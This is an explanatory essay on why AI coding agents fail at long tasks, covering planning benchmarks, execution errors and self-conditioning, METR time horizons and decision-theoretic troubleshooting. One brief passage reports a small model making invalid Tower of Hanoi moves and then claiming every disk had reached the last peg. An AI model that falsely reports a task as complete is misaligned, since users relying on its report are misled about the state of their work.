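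A coding agent that runs a test suite already has a kind of external checker, but tests check the result after the agent acts, while a plan checker can reject a step beforehand. This matters most for steps that cannot be undone, such as the database conversion. Nobody has a formal description of everything such a step might affect, so a plan checker is often unavailable in software work.

### Reasoning models against classical planners

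OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the names were random strings, it solved 37.3% of the problems, while earlier models had solved none.

o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which needed plans of at least 20 actions. When the researchers altered 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal, it correctly called 27 of them unsolvable but produced a full plan for 54 others. It was also expensive, at $42 per 100 problems. Fast Downward, a classical planner (a program written to search for plans), solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

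In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and plans could run to more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked its plan. A 2026 revision added newer models. The planners, which included Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, both winners of competition tracks, had 30 minutes per problem.

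| System | Ordinary names, of 360 | Random strings, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every planner on the ordinary version and came within three problems of the best one on the disguised version. It solved 44 of the 45 problems about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but it solved only 16 of the 45 about planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

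The model's written reasoning shows that it often recognised familiar problems behind the random strings. It identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But recognition does not seem to explain the score. With the names disguised, the model lost 7 of the 104 problems it had solved with ordinary names in the four domains it recognised, and 7 of 141 in the four it never recognised.

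These results are hard to explain by approximate retrieval of similar plans, because a plan of hundreds of steps for a newly generated problem is unlikely to have a close match in the training data. The model may still retrieve a method. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini use a well-known Blocksworld strategy of putting every block on the table and building the goal from there. This strategy also solves the Sussman anomaly in the same three moves. A human expert would probably use it too, and applying a known method correctly to a new case is a useful part of planning.

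The planners still have advantages. They run on a single processor core, while the models need large clusters of chips and far more energy. They are also much better at finding the shortest plan, which this test did not require. But somebody has to write the formal description before a planner can start, while a language model can start from a request in English.

Strong total scores may also hide a weakness in one kind of planning. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed small open models' answers to 1,040 questions about planning. Two abilities best explained which answers were right and which were wrong. One is judging single actions, such as whether the hand can pick up A now and what would change if it did. The other is judging what is possible over a whole plan, including which states the hand can ever reach and which facts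 must become true on the way to the goal. In the Sussman anomaly, for example, every plan must at some point leave A with nothing on top of it.

In their statistical model, the chance of a right answer is the product of the chances of success on the two abilities:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2),$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of an ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty on it, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Suppose the two chances are 0.9 and 0.3, so that $p$ is 0.27. Perfect judgement of single actions would raise $p$ only to 0.30. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the judgement of single actions but hardly changed the other ability. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the same plateau may not exist in a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

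### TravelPlanner and the fading question

In TravelPlanner, a benchmark closer to daily life, a model receives information about flights, hotels and restaurants and must plan a three- to seven-day trip that meets a traveller's conditions, such as a budget. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* that OpenAI's o1 produced a fully acceptable itinerary in only 15.6% of cases. Because o1 dates from 2024, its score is weak evidence about today's models.

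To find out why models failed, the researchers removed parts of the prompt and measured how much less probable the model's original plan became. A larger drop meant that the plan depended more on that part. The constraints had little influence, scoring below 25 on a scale where 100 would mean that they dominated the plan. The question, which contains the goal, also lost influence as plans grew longer, so a model could end up with an itinerary that no longer served the traveller's request.

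The constraints scored low, but even a small share of influence can matter. Llama 3.1 70B solved 38.8% of Blocksworld problems with the constraints in the prompt and only 9.8% without them. The much smaller Qwen2-7B solved 2.4% with them and 3.6% without, which suggests that it could not use them at all.

Researchers also disagree over whether TravelPlanner tests planning. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) call it a scheduling benchmark because the main difficulty is choosing items that fit together within limits. They argue that scheduling is, in the worst case, a mathematically easier class of problem than classical planning. But o1-preview solved nearly all the small Blocksworld problems, while o1 failed most of the travel ones, so worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to which problems a model will fail. A model can fail a task with many conditions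 even if the order of the steps is simple, and software jobs often have many conditions.

### When the facts emerge along the way

Classical planning assumes that the planner knows every relevant fact, that each action has one known effect, and that nothing else changes the world. The invoice repair breaks all three assumptions because the agent starts without knowing the database's age, the upgrade has a hidden second effect, and a colleague might change the configuration while the agent works.

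When an action's effects are uncertain, it can lead to any of several states, and a complete plan needs a branch for each. Ten such actions in a row, with two possible outcomes each, can produce $2^{10}$, or 1,024, branches. It is usually more sensible to plan a few steps, look at the result and revise. The agent then has to decide when to look, what to look for and whether the goal is still achievable, and classical planning tests measure little of this.

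*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared planning in advance with planning while acting. In the first setting, a model wrote a whole plan. In the second, it worked as an agent that could inspect the state or change it, and any action with unmet preconditions ended the attempt. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks at best when planning in advance and 40% when acting.

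An agent in this test could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out, so acting did not have to be worse. Only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a fresh look at the state, even though the instructions advised them to look when unsure. This explains why they gained so little from being able to look, but not why they did worse than models that couldn't look at all. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. The researchers deliberately chose older models without built-in reasoning, so newer agents may have overcome this problem.

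A benchmark with newer models seems to show the opposite. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, asked models for either a complete plan or the next one to three actions in a partly finished task whose earlier results they could see. A language model graded the answers.

| Model | Complete plans correct | Next actions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
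| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |

The two studies are compatible because their tasks differed. Sun and colleagues gave the model feedback and asked for only a few actions, while the agents in the other study had to seek feedback themselves and get every action right. Feedback makes the next step easier to choose, but an agent has to ask for it, and a long job requires many such choices.

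Sun and colleagues also gave models 400 deliberately impossible tasks. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory requirements, but only 40% of those with missing information. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 72% and 19%. Missing information is more worrying for a coding agent, because the agent may need to ask what the company intends before committing to a repair.

Revising a plan also depends on noticing that it has failed. In PlanBench's replanning test, GPT-4 was told of the unexpected change in the prompt and still found a valid new plan in only 48.1% of cases. An agent at work has to notice such changes itself. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues built a travel-booking system in which a classical planner directs language model agents. A successful booking can still break the plan, for example if its time conflicts with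 a later step. The system therefore checks each booking, corrects its description of the current state and plans again if necessary. The researchers warn that an agent observing the state can also be wrong, and then even a perfect planner starts from false facts.

### How far planning is the limit

The best language models now compete with dedicated planning programs on fully described problems, although in 2023 the PlanBench scores reasonably supported the claim that language models cannot plan. If planning limits coding agents today, the more likely difficulties are deciding what to find out, recognising when a goal is unreachable and changing the plan when the facts change. The evidence for these weaknesses comes from models that are at least several months old, and none of these tests included GPT-6 Astra.

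Planning is a bottleneck to the extent that an agent would finish more jobs if only its planning improved. Sun and colleagues tested roughly this on 400 tasks from two other benchmarks, in which agents use tools in a controlled setting. They used their own benchmark's criteria to refine the plans of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen model before execution, and all three then did better at the tasks. Poor plans had therefore caused some of these older models' failures. Because the experiment did not improve execution separately, we can't tell from it whether planning or execution caused more of them.

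## Execution: carrying out a plan without error

Execution errors can look like bad planning, but better plans won't prevent them. In 2025, researchers argued over whether reasoning models had failed a set of puzzles because they planned badly or because they made mistakes carrying out their plans.

### Apple's puzzles and the reply

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is simple. The player moves everything above the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the rest on top of it. The puzzle is difficult because it takes so many moves. A stack of $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

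In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more they never succeeded. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. For two of the puzzles, the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

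Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. Lawsen objected that a long solution might not fit in the answer, since at about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves for 13 disks would need more than the 64,000 tokens that the models could write. The models failed well before that size, so Lawsen argued that they had chosen to stop early, and cited an output in which a model had cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving them. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves, they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

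In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and responded to the objection about length by checking where the first wrong move occurred. With eight disks it came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it usually came within the first 100 of 1,023. Running out of room or abbreviating the answer would not cause a model to make an illegal move so early, so length limits don't explain most of these failures.

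A model that makes an early illegal move may still have learned the method. Sinha and colleagues observe that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they go wrong, and they classify this as a failure of execution. This would also explain why the written method made no difference, since a model that has already learned a method gains little from a copy of it. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model working without a chain of thought on seven disks. It made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with invalid moves for another 40 steps, and its output ended with the claim that all the disks had reached the last peg.

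The execution account fits River Crossing less well. In this puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is also present. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed after about four. A model that can make a hundred correct moves with disks is unlikely to fail so soon through accumulated errors alone. It more likely never had a workable plan. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. The puzzles may therefore have produced both planning and execution failures, and an experiment that separates the two has to remove planning from the task.

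### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed such an experiment. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "chair" is −30, "apple" is 52 and "river" is 14, and the words arrive in that order, one per turn, the correct answers are −30, 22 and 36. The words are the plan, because they determine what the model should look up and when, and the dictionary supplies the knowledge.

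The experiment measures two kinds of accuracy. Step accuracy is the share of updates that are correct given the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of attempts with no mistake up to a given turn. If the model answers −30, 21 and 35 in the example, the second update is wrong and the third is right, but the attempt counts as failed from the second turn on.

The researchers first tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with one word per turn and no chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Task accuracy then fell quickly, and even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though the task needed no extra knowledge and the smaller ones could do a single step just as well. A single-step benchmark would therefore have missed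 most of the difference between the models.

A second test measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six. With one, DeepSeek-R1 passed 100. The best results came from models trained to reason:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
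|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

### Errors that lead to more errors

In the first test, models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so their error rate was not constant. The length of the record may be one cause, since models often do worse with more text in the prompt. Sinha and colleagues also suspected what they call self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the record contains its earlier ones.

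To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own. When all of these answers were correct, any remaining loss of accuracy at turn 100 had to come from length. The researchers then put errors in a growing share of the answers while keeping the length the same. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as that share rose, so the errors also contributed to the loss.

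Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors planted in the history still made them less accurate. The researchers connect this to training models to predict the next token, since a long list of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another.

Thinking removed the self-conditioning effect in the Qwen3 models tested. With thinking switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. The models' chains of thought also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so those answers may have had less influence. Consistent with the second explanation, deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in non-thinking models. Telling a model to check its answers helped less.

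Deleting a coding agent's history removes its record of failed attempts, so the agent might repeat a repair it has already tried.

### How far a running sum resembles real work

Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long jobs. Each step of a running sum has exactly one correct action, whereas a repair may have several good next steps, and the agent's choice affects how many more it needs and how difficult they are. The model also gets no sign that it has made a mistake in the running sum, while an agent that edits the wrong line will often get an error message. However, the researchers also found self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks, including the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld.

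The biggest difference is that an agent can hand a repetitive job to ordinary software. A short program would add 2,176 numbers without error, and a search-and-replace command can edit all fourteen calls to `connect`. Lawsen's test of the 15-disk puzzle relied on the same shortcut. Shojaee and colleagues object that a model that uses a tool has not shown it can follow the steps itself. This is a fair objection if the question is how well the model reasons, but a correct program still gets the job done.

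Tools don't handle all of the execution, however. Deciding whether each of fourteen calls belongs to the upgraded library may require reading the code around it, which no simple command can do. The agent must also call the right tool with the right input each time. The running sum shows that a model can fail at this sort of work even with a perfect plan, but not how often that happens in real jobs.

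### From step accuracy to horizon

A simple formula connects step accuracy with the length of task a model can finish. Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability $p$. The chance of $H$ correct steps in a row is $p^H$. To find the length at which the model succeeds with probability $s$, set the two equal and take logarithms:

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

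An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without error (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 = −0.693 / −0.01005). At 99.9% accuracy per step, the number rises to about 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When $p$ is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99% to about 99.5% extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138, and another quarter of a point doubles it again. Sinha and colleagues call this an illusion of diminishing returns, because gains that look trivial on a test of single steps can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. By this formula, GPT-5's 2,176 steps at 80% correspond to a step accuracy of about 99.99%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's 432 to about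 99.95%, so a difference of about 0.04 points makes the horizon five times as long.

Lawsen uses the same mathematics to calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would have less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without error. Lawsen notes that other researchers have used such figures to argue that language models face a fundamental limit. Whether the formula is encouraging depends on whether step accuracy can keep rising.

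The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, with each step independent of the others, and that the model never recovers, so a single error ruins the task. Self-conditioning violates the first assumption, which makes the formula too optimistic. But the formula is too pessimistic about agents that can recover, since one that repaired half its errors would get about twice as far as predicted.

The Hanoi results also conflict with constant step accuracy. If half of the eight-disk attempts had failed by move 40, step accuracy would be about 98.3%. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always did. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the model went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks, though it managed more than 100 moves with ten. Larger puzzles seem to make each step less reliable, perhaps because the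 model has more disks to keep track of.

### METR's time horizons

The steps of real jobs are hard to count, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter.

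METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an agent on each task six times, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve predicts those success rates. They measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

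This measure is broader than the one in the running-sum experiment, because an agent in METR's tests has to plan, and it gets credit for a task even if it made mistakes and fixed them. METR also excludes jobs that are long only because they repeat something short, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem, as happens in the invoice service. A model's horizon therefore measures how well it carries tasks through, which includes more than execution in the narrow sense.

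Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked whether the simple formula might still work if it counted the minutes a human would need instead of steps. If so, an agent would have a fixed chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, and its 50% horizon would be like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took a good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

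The formula makes a prediction that is easy to test. In the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, the step accuracy cancels out:

$$\frac{H_{0.5}}{H_{0.8}} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} \approx 3.1.$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original horizon estimates were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 3.9. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the data were. Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, is much further from it. On the older of its two sets of tasks, METR (2026) estimates that model's horizon at 289 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11. The formula would have predicted an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

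### Why the two horizons are so far apart

One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. It might make most of its mistakes while learning how the system works, or it might get better at catching them. Its success rate would then fall more slowly on long tasks than the formula predicts. In 2026, Ord concluded from newer data that agents' failure rates do decline over the course of a task.

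Differences between tasks can produce the same pattern without any such change. For example, an agent could have a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of 16 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. Averaged over all the tasks, its 80% horizon would be 21 minutes and its 50% horizon 111 minutes, more than five times as long. The difficult tasks pull the average success rate below 80% early, while the easy ones keep it near 50% for a long time. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

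In METR's data, an agent's reliability varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent given six runs at each task always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of them. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours may therefore mean that it reliably completes some five-hour tasks and reliably fails others.

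Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve alone can't settle which explanation is right. The curve has the form

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 shows that the 50% horizon is $4^{1/\beta}$ times the 80% one. A ratio of 4 means that $\beta$ is 1, and Claude Opus 4.5's ratio means that it is just under 0.6. Zhao shows that any curve with $\beta$ below 1 could come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise during each task, provided that tasks differ enough from one another.

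Repeated runs of the same task show how much tasks differ in difficulty for an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all attempts at one-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if the tasks are equally difficult for it, but half the time if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Zhao used such pairs of runs from METR's public data to estimate this variation, and from that how the failure rate changes during a task.

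None of the main analyses clearly showed the failure rate falling over the course of a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, including Claude Opus 4.5, the results suggested that it rises. The newer data are less clear. Zhao could compare runs made at different times for five strong models, and the results suggested a rising rate for three of them. When the analysis used only tasks on which people had been timed, the results didn't suggest a rising rate for any of the ten strong models. The method also depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, for example that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Even if the rate does rise, the reason could be either that errors build up within a task, as in self-conditioning, or that the difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time people need.

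The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. If an agent's success rate is close to 80% throughout the range from 2 to 30 minutes, its 80% horizon could fall almost anywhere in that range. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is near the top of the range, so a small change in the data could move it a long way.

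METR's fitting method may also have widened the gap. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. In this kind of fit, too much regularization flattens the curve, which pushes the 50% and 80% horizons apart. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month were about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, so the ratio between them had dropped from 3.9 to less than 3. The 27-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 dates from before the correction.

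Differences between tasks are the best supported of these explanations, since they appear directly in the repeated runs. The ratio of 11 is therefore weak evidence against a constant error rate within each task, and no evidence that agents have learned to recover. The ratio still matters to users, because when a job must succeed four times out of five, a 50% horizon of nearly five hours is little help unless they can tell in advance whether the agent can do it.

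### The latest horizons and their limits

In January 2026, METR published new estimates after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The figures below are 50% horizons in minutes, and the ranges show how uncertain they are.

| Model | Older tasks | Newer tasks | Range for newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
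| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, so small differences between models mean little. The trend is much clearer, with the longest horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 onwards, and about every three months in the newer data since 2024. Kwa and colleagues attribute the earlier growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

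The models have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The newer set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. If an agent solves nearly all the long tasks, METR can't tell from the data how long a task would have to be for the agent's success rate to drop to half.

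The human completion times used to calculate horizons introduce further error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error as large as the normal variation between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and taking failed ones into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the horizon of any one model.

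Models have also improved at working without a chain of thought, which Sinha and colleagues found they could do for only a few steps before failing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon under this restriction at about 15 to 40 minutes, and reports much higher scores than before on tasks that require several sequential steps, such as chained look-ups. This estimate is also rough, because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the test.

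METR's tasks are easier to execute than most real work in that they are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored automatically. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. The people it hires don't know the project in advance, so it compares their times to those of a new employee or a freelancer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published in November, reports a broader set of measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

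In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of task that agents can complete on real research. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that agents could complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than such extrapolations predict. This is stronger evidence against the forecasts than against METR's measurements, which cover a different kind of task. Real work also includes unclear goals and missing information, so agents may be limited to shorter tasks there even if they execute their plans just as accurately.

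## Troubleshooting: finding out why a step failed

An agent that makes a mistake can still finish the job if it catches the mistake and repairs it. Suppose an agent gets a share $e$ of its steps wrong and repairs a share $r$ of those errors before they do any harm. Only the remaining errors can ruin the task, so the agent does as well as one that has an error rate of $e(1-r)$ and never repairs anything. With that rate, the formula for the 50% horizon becomes

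$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\left(1 - e(1-r)\right)}.$$

For an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong, the results are:

| Share of errors repaired | Harmful errors per 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 69 |
| 50% | 5 | 138 |
| 90% | 1 | 693 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 6,931 |

Repairing nine errors in ten lengthens the horizon about tenfold, as much as raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%. The formula somewhat overestimates the gain because it leaves out the steps that repairs take, some of which may be wrong. It also leaves out the effect of the original error, which stays in the record and can lead to more errors.

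### Six stages

Troubleshooting has six stages, and an agent can fail at any of them.

| Stage | What it needs | In the invoice repair |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A way to tell a right result from a wrong one | The service starts, but no invoices go out |
| Locating | A way to narrow down where things go wrong | Requests reach the service, but its connection to the database fails |
| Forming hypotheses | Knowledge of the system and more than one candidate cause | The database can't handle encryption, or its password has expired |
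| Testing | An experiment that would turn out differently under different hypotheses | Connect without encryption on a spare machine |
| Repairing | A change that removes the cause and breaks nothing else | Replace the old database |
| Confirming | A repeat of the conditions that produced the failure | Restart the service and send a test invoice |

The computer scientist Andreas Zeller calls a systematic version of this process scientific debugging. The programmer forms a hypothesis about the cause of the failure, predicts what an experiment would show if the hypothesis were true, and runs it. If the prediction fails, the programmer looks for another cause. If it holds, the programmer makes the hypothesis more precise and tests it again, until it explains the whole failure.

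Faults are hardest to notice and locate when nothing crashes. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fault in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. A function that works out whether a model's inputs and outputs are independent of each other returned a wrong table for models nested inside other models. An agent that saw only the final output edited the code, ran it again and got the same wrong table, so it could tell that the edit had failed but not why.

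Checking what each function received and returned would have located the fault much faster. One function received correct data and returned a wrong matrix, so the fault had to be inside it. A line in that function filled part of the matrix with ones instead of copying the actual values.

Forming hypotheses depends on knowing how the parts of a system fit together. In *Between Promise and Pain*, Cornacchia, Alabdulaal and colleagues (2025) wrote 112 questions about a hotel-booking application and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them. The model got 59% right when given plain-language descriptions of the code and 93% when given the code itself. The gap was widest for questions about how a request travels through the application, where it scored 19% with the descriptions and 88% with the code. With both, it scored 89% overall, slightly lower than with the code alone.

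### Choosing what to try first

When a failure has several possible causes, the order in which fixes are tried affects how long the repair takes. *Decision Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) treats choosing that order as weighing probabilities against costs. It considers three kinds of action: observing a device, repairing a component and observing the result, and changing the device's configuration and observing the result. For example, if a computer can't print over a network but prints after a switch to local printing, the network connection becomes a likely cause.

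They also restate a result from a 1995 article by Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse. Under certain assumptions, a program can find the best sequence of observations and repairs in time proportional to the number of components. With ten components, this avoids comparing more than 3.6 million possible orders.

In an invented example, an invoice service is running, but no other program can connect to it. There is exactly one fault, in the configuration, the library or the port (the numbered channel other programs use to reach the service).

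| Cause | Probability | Minutes to try the fix | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Library | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Port | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

After each fix the agent can see at once whether it worked. If it tries the likeliest cause first, it always spends 10 minutes on the configuration. Half the time it then spends 2 minutes on the library, and in the 20% of cases where the port is at fault it spends another minute on that. The average is

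$$10 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 11.2 \text{ minutes}.$$

If it goes by probability per minute instead, it starts with the port, then tries the library, and leaves the configuration until last:

$$1 + 0.8 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7.6 \text{ minutes}.$$

Comparing two neighbouring causes in the sequence, $i$ and $j$, shows why this order is best. Their probabilities are $p_i$ and $p_j$, and trying their fixes takes effort $c_i$ and $c_j$. Trying $i$ first avoids the effort of trying $j$ whenever $i$ is the cause, which saves $p_i c_j$ on average. The opposite order saves $p_j c_i$. So $i$ should come first if $p_i c_j > p_j c_i$, or equivalently $p_i / c_i > p_j / c_j$. The rule assumes that a failed fix leaves no damage behind and doesn't change the effort needed for the next one, which doesn't hold if an agent leaves every failed patch in the code.

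Some tests repair nothing but rule out causes. The information in a yes-or-no test, measured in bits, is

$$-q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the probability of a yes. A test that separates the configuration from the other two causes has even odds, so it yields 1 bit, the most that any yes-or-no test can. A test for the port yields only 0.72 bits, because the answer will probably be no.

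The most informative test isn't always worth running, however. After the configuration test, the agent would have a 50% chance of needing to spend 10 minutes on the configuration. Otherwise it would try the port and then, if necessary, the library, which would take 2.2 minutes on average. Repairs would average 6.1 minutes, so testing first is faster than the 7.6-minute order only if the test takes less than a minute and a half. A test is worth much more when a wrong fix would take a long time or be permanent, such as converting the company's only database.

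Trying one plausible patch after another can be slower than any fixed order. Suppose the agent picks a cause at random each time, using the probabilities in the table, and learns nothing from failed attempts. It then needs $1/p$ attempts on average to pick a cause with probability $p$, so the expected number of attempts is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3.33 + 0.2 × 5, or 3. The average attempt takes 5.8 minutes, so the expected total is 17.4 minutes.

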